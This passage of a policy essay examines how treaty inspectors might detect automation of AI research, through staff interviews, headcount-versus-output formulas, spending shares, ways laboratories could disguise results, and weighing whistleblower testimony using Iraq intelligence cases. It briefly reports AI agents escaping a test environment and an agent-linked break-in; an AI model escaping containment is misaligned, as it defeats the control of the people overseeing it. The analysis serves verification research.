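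| 3. Who wrote the code, and who read it? | The researcher wrote much of it and a colleague read it | Agents wrote it and a person read the risky parts | Agents wrote and reviewed it |
| 4. When did you last reject an agent's proposal, and why? | Today, because of a basic mistake | Last week, for a reason specific to the research | Cannot remember, or only because of a budget limit |
| 5. Who approved the last large training run, and what did they read? | A named manager, who argued over the plan with the team | A named manager, who questioned a memo written by AI | A manager who signed without reading, or nobody |
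| 6. What did agents do yesterday without asking anyone? | Ran tests | Ran small experiments and changed shared code | Started large runs and divided chips between projects |
| 7. What stopped when the agents were last offline? | Very little; people worked more slowly | Most experiments; people went on planning | All research |
| 8. What waited for you when you were last on holiday? | The researcher's experiments | Choices that only the researcher could make | Nothing |
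| 9. What did you do last Tuesday? | Wrote code and studied results | Instructed agents and checked their work | Work that the research did not depend on |
| 10. What did you do a year ago that agents do now? | Some debugging | Designing and analysing experiments | Choosing what to study |

Question 7 is meant to show how much the research depends on AI, and question 8 how much it depends on the person. A laboratory at high automation and one at full automation might both come to a halt without their agents, but only the fully automated one could carry on without its researchers. The holiday in question 8 has to be long enough, because agents that go a week without instructions may be following a plan that people made the week before. The interviewer can also ask whether a colleague stood in, or choose a period when the whole team was away.

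An interruption affects many people at once, so an inspector can ask ten of them about the same day and compare their answers. Gioino reports that OpenAI paused training in September 2026, for the second time in three months, after its agents had again escaped from a test environment. A pause like that would let an inspector ask every team which research continued. This would be a rough test, because people can spend a short interruption on jobs they had been putting off, which makes their work seem less dependent on AI than it is.

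Some honest answers will be wrong. A researcher who picked one idea from an agent's list of 20 may remember it a month later as their own. The inspector should ask to see the researcher's notes from the day they picked the idea. Questions 1, 3, 5 and 6 concern actions that normally leave a record with a date and a name. If AI tools read those records for the inspectors, people should check a sample of the results. Chan described the tools that investigators used on the agents' records from the break-in at Hugging Face as "super, super unreliable".

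Most laboratories will not fit into one column. One team might let agents write all the code but debate every training run for days, while another hardly looks at its agents' proposals. Adding up the answers would hide these differences and give each person equal weight, although three people who direct 10,000 agents may account for more of the laboratory's research than a conventional team of 40.

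Sampling experiments would work better than sampling people. The inspector could pick 50 from the log at random, giving those that used more computing power a greater chance of selection, and then ask to meet whoever was responsible for each. If agents had proposed 30 of the 50, the estimate for the whole laboratory would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This is too imprecise to enforce a limit of, say, 65%. But the inspector might also find that nobody at the laboratory could explain 20 of the experiments, which a staff survey would not show.

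### The last human task

Even accurate answers, like headcount, may give little warning of full automation. Chan and colleagues point out that when AI takes over the last essential human task, such as setting the direction of research, progress might accelerate dramatically while most measures of automation hardly change.

As a simplified example, suppose an experiment takes ten working days without AI. A researcher spends one day choosing it, five writing the code and three analysing the results, and running it on the chips takes one day.

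| Who does the work | Days per experiment | Speed compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People do everything | 10 | 1 |
| AI codes and analyses, ten times as fast as people | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| AI codes and analyses, 100 times as fast | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| AI also chooses the experiment, 100 times as fast | 1.09 | 9.2 |

Between the second and third rows the AI becomes ten times faster at its tasks, but the laboratory speeds up by only about a third, because each experiment still has to wait a day for the researcher. In both cases the researcher would tell an interviewer that the agents do the coding and analysis and the researcher makes the choices. In the last row the AI makes the choices too, which would change the researcher's answer, and the laboratory's speed nearly doubles. If computing took only a tenth of a day per experiment, letting the AI make the choices would make the laboratory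 about six times as fast.

Real laboratories run many experiments at once, and it is disputed how strictly the remaining human tasks limit them. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If people used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could at most double their output of code. An eightfold rise means either that other work limits coding less strictly than this, or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and in every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. He noted that colleagues disagreed and that only Claude had checked the mathematics. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that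 the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

AI also seems to be getting better at choosing what to do next. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude and a human researcher each picked the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score against the human rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks. A verifier would probably want to read that part most.

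Inspectors should therefore concentrate on the tasks that people still do, and ask how much difference those people make. Suppose a researcher rejected 40 of an agent's 100 proposals in March, 15 in June and two in September. The researcher could truthfully say "I choose the experiments" in all three months. The agent might have learned the researcher's taste, or the researcher might have stopped reading carefully, but either way the laboratory would lose little by September if it left the choice to the agent. Inspectors should still ask about the two rejections, in case they prevented something serious.

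A laboratory could test this more directly by having researchers, on a random sample of occasions, write down their own choice of experiment before they see the agent's. Inspectors could then compare how the two sets of experiments turned out. The test would require little of the laboratory and, unlike the surveys, would not rely on researchers' opinions of their own usefulness.

A laboratory might also hand the last task to AI the day after an inspector leaves. The short visits described earlier would help if inspectors asked everyone the questions about holidays and rejected proposals. If 20 of a laboratory's 1,000 technical staff chose its experiments and each had two visits a year, an inspector would see one of them about every six working days and would probably learn of a sudden change within a week or two. But if the laboratory dismissed all 20 on the day it handed over their work,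 those visits would stop, and the first sign of the change would be their absence from the staff list.

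## Comparing a laboratory's staff with its output

A laboratory's staff list can be useful evidence of automation long before the staff starts to shrink. If 40 researchers achieve in a year what used to take 400, a verifier can reasonably ask whether AI did some of the work. This comparison requires a count of researchers, a measure of the laboratory's output and a rough figure for its computing power.

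### Inferences from missing scientists

The best-known inference of this kind was drawn from missing papers. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

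Flyorov was right about the secrecy, but he could not have learned from the journals how far the work had progressed. American physicists had begun to withhold papers voluntarily in 1940, two years before the army took over the bomb project. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the British programme, so his letter added to other evidence.

Rotblat wanted scientists to look for such signs systematically. Organisations of scientists and technologists would keep a register of their colleagues and note when people changed workplace or stopped publishing. They would also look for university projects started without proper justification, and for projects that recruited more young scientists and engineers than their declared purpose warranted. Rotblat thought they could do this without appearing to spy on anyone. He expected it to work best once the weapons laboratories had closed and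 scientists generally knew what their colleagues were doing. In undemocratic countries, he thought, the official inspectors would have to be much more vigilant.

A register like this could help find a covert AI project that was still recruiting people. Publication gaps would be less useful than they were in 1942, because many AI companies already keep their best methods secret. A verifier would have to look for a change, such as 30 specialists in one technique who all stop publishing in the same spring.

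Automation can also produce the opposite pattern, in which people leave. The IAEA treated the dispersal of Iraq's centrifuge staff as evidence that the programme had not revived. If the staff of an AI project disperse, the project may have ended, or AI agents may have taken it over. Inspectors cannot distinguish these cases using the register, but they might be able to using the laboratory's results, because a project that has ended stops producing improvements.

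### Who counts as a researcher

Chan and colleagues propose researcher headcount as measure 11 on their list. They would count AI researchers by team and seniority, excluding business and legal staff and anyone who builds products on top of existing models. Personnel departments already hold these records, so the count would cost little.

Output per researcher depends on how a laboratory separates product work from research. If it reclassifies 300 product engineers as researchers, this figure falls even though nobody's work has changed. Negotiators would have to agree on a definition of "researcher" at the start and use it every year.

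| Record | What it adds | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared headcount | Researchers by team and seniority | The laboratory decides who counts |
| Payroll | Whom the laboratory pays, and how much | Leaves out contractors and people on loan |
| Professional profiles | An outside estimate of hiring and departures | People update them late, and LinkedIn no longer runs a service in mainland China |
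| Author lists | Names of people who worked on a particular model | Companies choose whom to list, and some publish no list |

Profiles and author lists are the only records here that a verifier can get without the laboratory's help. Baker and colleagues classify such open-source information as a supplement to stronger methods. Payroll records are harder to fake because they have to agree with tax and bank records.

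Chan and colleagues would also record how performance varies between researchers, using salaries, code contributions or computing budgets as rough measures. A widening gap could mean that AI tools help some people far more than others. Computing budgets may be the most useful of these measures to a verifier. If 20 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers control most of the chips that its agents use, the average for all 1,000 is a poor guide to how the work gets done.

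Headcount also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Chan and colleagues mention funding cycles, the labour market and changes of strategy. A laboratory that loses an investor may dismiss a third of its researchers, yet its models may keep improving for several months because of experiments those researchers had already run.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory's research staff grows from 1,000 to 1,100 in a year, while its research output and its computing power both rise fourfold. Output per researcher has risen by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.1, or about 3.6.

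Some of that increase comes from the chips, because researchers with more computing power can run more and larger experiments. Economists often separate such contributions with this formula:

output = A × labour^a × compute^(1−a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much researchers matter compared with chips. Doubling the staff with the same chips raises output by 41% if a is 0.5 and by 23% if a is 0.3. A covers everything that affects output besides the number of researchers and the amount of computing power.

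If a is 0.5, the extra staff account for a factor of 1.05 (the square root of 1.1) and the extra chips for a factor of 2 (the square root of 4). Together they explain about a 2.1-fold rise. Output rose fourfold, so the unexplained factor is 4 ÷ 2.1, or about 1.9. If a is 0.3, staff and chips explain a 2.7-fold rise, and the unexplained factor is about 1.5.

The result depends heavily on the figure for computing power. The table keeps the same staff and the same fourfold rise in output.

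| Rise in computing power | Unexplained factor if a = 0.5 | Unexplained factor if a = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 8 times | 1.3 | 0.9 |

An undeclared cluster that doubled the laboratory's computing power would account for most or all of the mismatch. An unexplained factor of 1.9 could therefore be a sign of hidden chips, which a treaty might also forbid.

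Nobody knows the right value of a for AI research. Anthropic has estimated that overall progress would double only once AI had raised its staff's productivity by about ten times as much as it had so far. Redwood Research takes this to mean a speed-up of roughly 40 times, which it thinks is far too high, and guesses that about five times would be enough. With computing power held constant, a is about 0.43 if a fivefold speed-up doubles progress, and about 0.19 if it takes a fortyfold one. In the example, the unexplained factor would then be 1.7 or 1.3. These estimates concern making each person faster, which probably helps more than hiring extra people who have to coordinate, so the right value for headcount may be even lower.

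The formula also assumes that enough researchers could make up for any shortage of chips. Some economists think researchers and chips are closer to complements in frontier experiments, like drivers and lorries, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

The formula can also estimate how much labour is missing. In the example, computing power and output rose by the same factor, so if A stayed the same, labour must have risen fourfold too, whatever the value of a. That would be the equivalent of 4,000 researchers, but the laboratory has declared 1,100. AI agents, contractors or undeclared staff might be doing the work of the other 2,900. A better method could also have made the 1,100 more productive, in which case A rose and no labour is missing.

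Economists have the same difficulty with national economies. They call the growth that labor and capital do not explain total factor productivity, and in 1956 Moses Abramovitz described it as a measure of our ignorance. A verifier who finds a factor of 1.9 knows that the declared staff and chips do not account for the results, and has a reason to interview the people who ran the most productive projects.

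It is unclear what factor to expect from an honest laboratory. Research usually gets harder as a field matures. Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up the usual pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research followed the same pattern, the unexplained factor would normally be a little below 1, so even a factor of exactly 1 might be weak evidence of help from AI.

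### Spending on chips and on people

Measure 13 on Chan and colleagues' list is the share of research spending that goes to computing:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Companies already track what they spend on staff and computing for their budgets and taxes, so Chan and colleagues rate computing's share of research spending as highly feasible to measure. This share should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do. But it also rises when a laboratory pays for larger training runs, when chips become more expensive, or when someone wastes computing power.

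Suppose that in the example each researcher costs $1 million a year, computing costs $4 billion at the start, and there are no other costs. The capital share is then 80%. After computing power rises fourfold at the same price per unit, the laboratory spends $16 billion on computing and $1.1 billion on people, and the share is 94%. The share would be the same whether the new chips ran AI researchers or one enormous training run designed by people. If the price per unit had halved, the share would be 88%.

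The capital share is also least sensitive when a verifier would need it most. If computing costs double to $32 billion, cutting the research staff from 1,100 to 50 would raise the share only from 97% to 99.8%. A verifier would do better to look at the payroll directly, which would fall from $1.1 billion to $50 million. Competition for talent can distort the payroll too, by raising salaries without adding researchers.

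### What to count as output

Choosing a measure of output is harder than counting people. Software companies can easily count code, but the count can be very misleading, as Anthropic's figures show. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, the figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026).

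A verifier who measured output by the amount of code would conclude that each engineer had become 45 times as productive. METR, which had far better evidence, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Part of the gap between staff and output comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and no company would have assigned someone to it for that long. Anthropic also found that human review of code had become a bottleneck, so code can pile up faster than people can use it.

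Other companies show the same gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If staff numbers stayed the same, a verifier would see output grow to as much as 2.8 times its earlier level when measuring coding activity, but only 1.3 times when counting releases.

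Code counts also depend on what managers ask for. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. A laboratory under a treaty could instead lower its count by having its agents combine many small changes into a few large ones.

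The comparison works much better when people and AI attempt the same problem and are scored on the same scale. Anthropic gave agents an open question in AI safety and scored progress as the share of the gap closed between a baseline result and the best possible one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing. If the two people worked 40 hours each, they made more progress per hour than the agents, which did better by working ten times as many hours. A headcount would include none of the agents' hours. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and few research problems can be scored this easily.

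For a whole laboratory, Chan and colleagues also propose measuring how much less computing power a model needs each year to reach the same score. If it needs half as much as last year, the laboratory's methods have become twice as efficient. This figure is a true ratio, whereas "four times as good" has no clear meaning for a benchmark score. But a laboratory may have to train extra models to calculate the figure, and it does not show whether people or AI found the improvements.

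Another option is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Laboratories rarely publish it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures in November 2026 and suggested that laboratories use them to set common limits. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Reinforcement learning after pretraining does not affect the loss, so a laboratory whose agents worked only on that stage could make its models much more capable while its loss stayed the same.

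### Testing the method on Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic included something close to a staff-to-output comparison. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other laboratories. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

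The low end of that range would hardly justify a question, while the high end would be a serious matter under a treaty. An outside verifier with only published figures would do worse. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The steady acceleration became clear only when the unreleased models were included.

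A verifier could also compare the unexplained factor with the laboratory's own account of its AI use. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes the index behind this estimate. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No task reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

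If the 26% of work that Claude led took no human time and everything else took as long as before, staff could put about 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74) as much effort into the rest. A doubling of pace would mean that AI also sped up much of the work that people still led, or that the index understates AI's part.

The index and the staff-to-output comparison have different weaknesses, so it is useful to have both. A laboratory could lower its index by changing the instructions to the model that does the rating, but this would not change its payroll or the quality of its models. If a laboratory declared that AI led 5% of its research but the unexplained factor was 1.9, inspectors could ask to rate a sample of the tasks themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such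 figures, with about as much access as the company's own risk teams. A foreign government would probably want its own inspectors.

### DeepSeek and the false alarm

Small, efficient laboratories are a problem for the method. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. In the company's own tests, V3 matched or beat the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 on most benchmarks. DeepSeek's paper lists 199 contributors, while Scher and colleagues counted 559 for Llama 3. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million for the largest Llama 3 model.

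If the two models count as equal output, DeepSeek produced its model with 36% of the people and 9% of the computing power. The formula gives an unexplained factor of 5.6 if a is 0.5 and 7.3 if a is 0.3, about three to five times as large as in the worked example. A verifier who relied on the formula in January 2025 would have had strong reason to suspect that AI was doing DeepSeek's research.

AI was almost certainly not the explanation. In METR's trial that spring, experienced developers were slower when they used AI. DeepSeek had designed V3 so that only about 5% of the model is active for each word it processes, which makes training much cheaper. It could also build on published research, including a detailed paper Meta had released five months earlier. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which would have let DeepSeek benefit from the work of people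 OpenAI had paid.

The figures were not quite comparable either. DeepSeek noted that its total left out earlier research and experiments. Meta's list included people who worked on smaller models and on images and speech.

Comparing a laboratory with its own past would be safer. DeepSeek had a small team before V3 as well as after it, so its low headcount would have looked normal. A verifier would look for a year in which its output per researcher rose much faster than its computing power. False alarms would still occur, because a single good idea can cause a jump, and V3 contained several. But an idea usually produces one jump, while AI that keeps improving should raise the pace year after year. The verifier would have to wait at least another year to tell which had happened, unless the laboratory explained the idea to inspectors in confidence.

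Comparisons with other laboratories can still help identify the cause. When one company finds a better method, its rivals usually lag for a while. If the unexplained factor rose at five laboratories at once, a single company's idea would be an unlikely cause. AI would be more plausible, but so would a published breakthrough that all five had adopted.

### How a laboratory could disguise the ratio

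A laboratory that wanted to hide automation would try to make its staff look larger or its output look smaller. It could do both legally in most countries today.

A laboratory could claim that 2,000 contractors abroad had done the extra work. The verifier would then have to inspect the contractors' employer too, perhaps in a country outside the treaty. Counting only staff would also make honest laboratories that rely heavily on contractors look more automated than they are. Counting all paid hours of research, whoever the employer, would treat both cases the same way, but the verifier would still need to check the contracts.

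A laboratory could pad its staff list to hide automation. In the worked example, with a at 0.5, it would need about 2,800 listed researchers, about 1,700 more than it has, to bring the unexplained factor down from 1.9 to 1.2. At $300,000 each, the extra researchers would cost about $500 million a year, which a leading laboratory could afford. But all 1,700 would know they had little or nothing to do, and any of them could become a whistleblower. Reclassifying product engineers as researchers would be cheaper and safer, because they do real work and might not know they were listed as researchers. Inspectors could catch this by asking a sample of listed researchers which experiments they had worked on.

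A laboratory can keep its best models to itself. Suppose output in the example really rose fourfold but the verifier saw only a twofold rise. With a at 0.5, the unexplained factor would be 0.95, and the verifier would notice nothing wrong. A company that depends on sales cannot withhold a model indefinitely, but a state laboratory may never need to release one. The comparison is therefore of little use unless inspectors can see internal results, and Anthropic's redactions show how reluctant companies are to publish them. Inspectors could ask staff which model they use for their own work, since a laboratory with a stronger unreleased model will probably use it for research.

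A laboratory could make its results look more ordinary by **overstating the number of chips it uses for research**, for example by labelling chips that serve customers as research chips. This trick is the easiest to detect at a declared laboratory, because the people who allocate computing power would know about it, and hardware monitoring might eventually confirm it.

A laboratory that used several of these tricks at once would have to keep its payroll, computing records and employees' statements consistent with one another.

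### Why headcount may rise before it falls

Chan and colleagues predict that headcount may not fall until just before full automation. They cite an argument by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb about "O-ring" automation, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In O-ring work, one bad step can ruin the whole product. When machines take over some steps, people can concentrate on the rest and do them better, and each person becomes more valuable.

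A laboratory whose agents write all the code might therefore hire more researchers to choose experiments and check results. In the worked example, headcount rose by 10% in the year when the equivalent of 2,900 workers may have joined the research. A verifier who watched only headcount would have seen the human workforce grow.

Suppose AI takes over the last essential task in the following year, and the laboratory cuts its staff from 1,100 to 50 while output and computing power both double. The unexplained factor for that year is 6.6 if a is 0.5, and still 3.1 if a is 0.3. Any verifier would notice figures that large, but only after the change had happened. Chan and colleagues describe many of their measures as lagging indicators for this reason.

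The laboratory could also keep all 1,100 people on the payroll after AI had taken over their work. The unexplained factor would then be only 1.4 with a at 0.5, or 1.2 with a at 0.3, which a good idea or a counting error could produce. Salaries of $1.1 billion would be a small expense for a state that was spending $32 billion on computing and wanted to hide what it had achieved. The staff would still know that they were no longer needed for the research, so inspectors would have to learn this from them, in interviews or on regular visits.

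## Weighing testimony before acting on it

If one of those 1,100 employees tells an inspector that people no longer do any essential part of the research, the employee may be right. They may also have assumed that the whole laboratory works the way one team does, be angry with a manager, or be repeating a story supplied by a rival government. The inspector can't tell which from the statement alone, and has to decide how far to believe it before taking any step that could expose the employee or harm the laboratory.

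Governments weighed testimony badly before the 2003 Iraq war. They trusted an informant who was lying, and quoted only half of what a better one had told them. Official inquiries later documented both mistakes.

### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum abroad and told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he claimed that Iraq had built seven units to evade UN inspectors and that three had begun production. The foreign service passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent American analysts almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001.

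Nobody at the agency tried to find out whether he was honest. Its human-intelligence branch saw its job as passing reports along and left the question to the analysts, who could judge only whether his story was technically plausible, which it was. The foreign service would not let the Americans question him, partly on the grounds that he spoke no English, but an American official who met him in May 2000 found his English excellent.

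There were other warnings. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the vehicles took at one site, but analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his account, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That December, a CIA officer objected that his story had improved over time and that he had become less forthcoming once he had permission to stay.

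The official American estimate of October 2002 nevertheless expressed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to several sources. These were Curveball and three people who had each supplied one report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of the three a fabricator in May but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again. Another took back his story a year later. Curveball's claims were included in the case for war without a caveat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, an account of a presidential commission's findings.

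After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began. He had also said he was present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was not in Iraq at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports. Its investigators suspected he had lied to get asylum.

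Personnel records would have exposed much of this, but no UN inspectors were in Iraq between December 1998 and November 2002 to ask for them. Inspectors with a right to see a laboratory's staff list could check an informant's dates of employment in a day.

### Hussein Kamel

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran Iraq's weapons programmes until he fled to Jordan in August 1995. Two weeks later he spent about three hours with officials from the IAEA and UNSCOM, the UN's inspectorate for Iraq in the 1990s. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), he told them that "all weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed". He added that Iraq had kept the means to start again, including blueprints, missile moulds and two hidden launchers.

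American leaders later cited Kamel's defection to argue that Iraq was dangerous. According to Democracy Now!, President Bush mentioned him in a televised address in October 2002, and Secretary of State Colin Powell did so at the Security Council the following February. Newsweek then obtained the record of the 1995 meeting, and the public learned that Kamel had also said the weapons were gone.

Officials had some reason to doubt Kamel. Tim Dowse, a senior British intelligence official, told the Iraq Inquiry that Kamel may not have been as well placed to know about chemical weapons as about biological ones (*UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*). Kamel, however, said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He also contradicted himself about when Iraq destroyed its biological weapons, telling an inspector that it was after inspections began and a moment later that it was before.

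An informant can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another, so inspectors should ask how the person knows each thing they claim. They should also ask what the person gains by claiming it. Kamel had turned against the regime and told the inspectors he would work against it, so he had little reason to clear it of anything. His statement that the weapons were gone was therefore more credible than an accusation would have been, although he may have wanted credit for destroying them.

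Kamel's defection had the opposite effect. It exposed a campaign of deception directed from the top, and Dowse told the Iraq Inquiry that this "very much coloured our approach thereafter". In June 1996 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee rejected Iraq's claim to have destroyed its biological programme. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, which the Iraq Inquiry (2016) quotes, later gave the defection as one reason the committee had changed its view "in the apparent absence of underpinning reliable intelligence".

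The distrust was understandable. After the defection, Iraq admitted that its earlier declarations had been deliberately misleading, and in 1996 it admitted that it had burned documents just before handing over the rest. But distrust can become impossible to dispel. According to Time's summary of the CIA's own review of its errors, the agency believed Saddam was lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before. CIA analysts even treated years of fruitless searches for the mobile laboratories as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

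An AI laboratory that had once made a false declaration would face suspicion, and inspectors could reasonably demand more evidence from it than from others. But a thorough search that finds nothing should still lower their suspicion, because that result is more likely at an innocent laboratory than at a guilty one.

### How far one report should change a verifier's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of such changes. It is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a verifier starts with a 5% belief that a laboratory has crossed the line set by a treaty. If the laboratory has crossed it, there is a 60% chance that someone will report this. If it has not, there is a 5% chance of a false report, whether from error, malice or a rival's plot. When a report arrives, the verifier's belief should become:

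(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 39%

Among 1,000 such laboratories, 50 would have crossed the line, and 30 of those would produce a report. About 47 of the other 950 would also produce one. A verifier who believed every report would therefore be wrong more often than right, even though a laboratory that has crossed the line is 12 times as likely to produce a report as one that has not.

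A second report, from someone who reached the same conclusion independently, raises belief to 88%. If the second person is only repeating what the first one told them, the report leaves belief at 39%. A verifier will often be unsure which kind of report it has. The table shows how that doubt affects belief, assuming that a person who copies would come forward whether or not the accusation was true.

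| Chance that the second report is a copy | Belief after both reports |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 88% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 100% | 39% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of copying removes much of the value of a second report. Engineers who work on one team, eat together and share a chat channel will often get their beliefs from the same source, with no intention to deceive.

A trusted go-between can also hide a weak source. The Iraq Inquiry describes how Britain's Secret Intelligence Service issued reports in 2002 from an established informant who was quoting someone else. The service trusted the informant because other evidence had supported his earlier reports on other subjects, though it warned readers that the person he quoted had links to Iraqi opposition groups. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), the Butler review faulted "over-reliance"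 on questionable human sources.

The verifier's starting belief matters as much as the reports. If it had been 1% instead of 5%, one report would have raised it only to 11%. All these figures are illustrative, because nobody has data on how often people would falsely accuse a laboratory of automating its research. An inspectorate could gradually estimate that rate by recording what it found each time it followed up a report.

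### Screening reports

The verifier should know who its informants are, even if it tells nobody else. It can then check that they worked where and when they claim, and question them again when new evidence appears. Rotblat wanted inspectors to look into the informant's good faith before they acted. Inspectors also need to be able to meet the informant. American officials could not meet Curveball until a year after the invasion of Iraq. If a national intelligence agency passes on a report but will not let inspectors question its source, the report could justify questioning the laboratory, but it should not count as testimony.

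Rotblat proposed ignoring anonymous reports to prevent hoaxes, which he feared could cause an international crisis. Ignoring them would also make the remaining reports more convincing. Suppose a third of true reports and four-fifths of false ones are anonymous. If the verifier ignores them, the chance of a usable report falls from 60% to 40% at a guilty laboratory, and from 5% to 1% at an innocent one. A single report then raises the verifier's belief that the laboratory is guilty to 68% instead of 39%.

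The drawback is that the chance of hearing nothing about a real violation rises from 40% to 60%, which is hard to justify if a laboratory has only a handful of people left who could report. This approach would also exclude frightened people. Fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40% of the whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, all of whom reported in the end. One of the 30 cases is the Panama Papers, in which an anonymous source gave journalists the files of a law firm that set up offshore companies. The journalists could check the documents without knowing who had sent them.

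A verifier could ask questions and request records in response to an anonymous report, but require a known informant or independent evidence before doing anything more intrusive. Informants could also report through a lawyer who knows their name and can pass questions back to them.

Informants should be protected right away, because a truthful one may be in danger long before anyone can confirm the story. Rewards should wait for the independent confirmation that Baker and colleagues would require.

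Penalties should apply only to people who knowingly made false statements. An engineer who overestimates how many experiments the agents choose has made an ordinary mistake, and if that engineer were punished, colleagues would keep their own estimates to themselves. Inspectors also need to distinguish lying from having taken part in the wrongdoing. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases had taken part, and such people often know the most about it.

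Inspectors can test whether two informants are independent by asking each how they learned each fact and tracing it back to whoever saw it. If both make the same unusual mistake, one has probably copied the other or both have read the same document. They might also share a lawyer, a former employer or a political group. In the case of Iraq, the CIA concluded that an exile organisation, the Iraqi National Congress, had directed one informant who reported a possible new nuclear facility. It found no evidence that the organisation had coached another informant, known as Curveball.

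When the verifier discredits an informant, it has to find every assessment that relied on them. In 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated a warning that one of its informants was a fabricator, but it did not attach the warning to his original report, so analysts who used the report had to remember the warning. An inspectorate could give each informant a code number, put it on every document that uses their information, and recalculate the affected conclusions when it withdraws the number.

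Artificial intelligence will make testimony harder to weigh. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, former CIA officer Mulligan (2026) warns that an informant can now give a language model the names and work of real colleagues and get back a plausible false story. Convincing forged documents used to require an intelligence service's help, but now anyone can make them. An employee who wanted to frame a laboratory could invent a month of agent logs in an afternoon. If the laboratory had already given the verifier cryptographic hashes of its real logs, the forgeries would not match, though a guilty laboratory might have submitted hashes of false logs.

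### From questions to an inspection

At 39%, the verifier has too little evidence to accuse anyone but enough to warrant some response. Baker and colleagues recommend a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The table adapts their ideas to a single report about AI research automation.

| Step | What the verifier does | Cost to an innocent laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Asks the laboratory to explain an apparent discrepancy | A few hours of a manager's time |
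| Records | Compares experiment logs, approvals and chip use with the declaration | Some staff time and a small risk to secrets |
| Further interviews | Questions the people named in the records, and their colleagues | Disruption and worry among staff |
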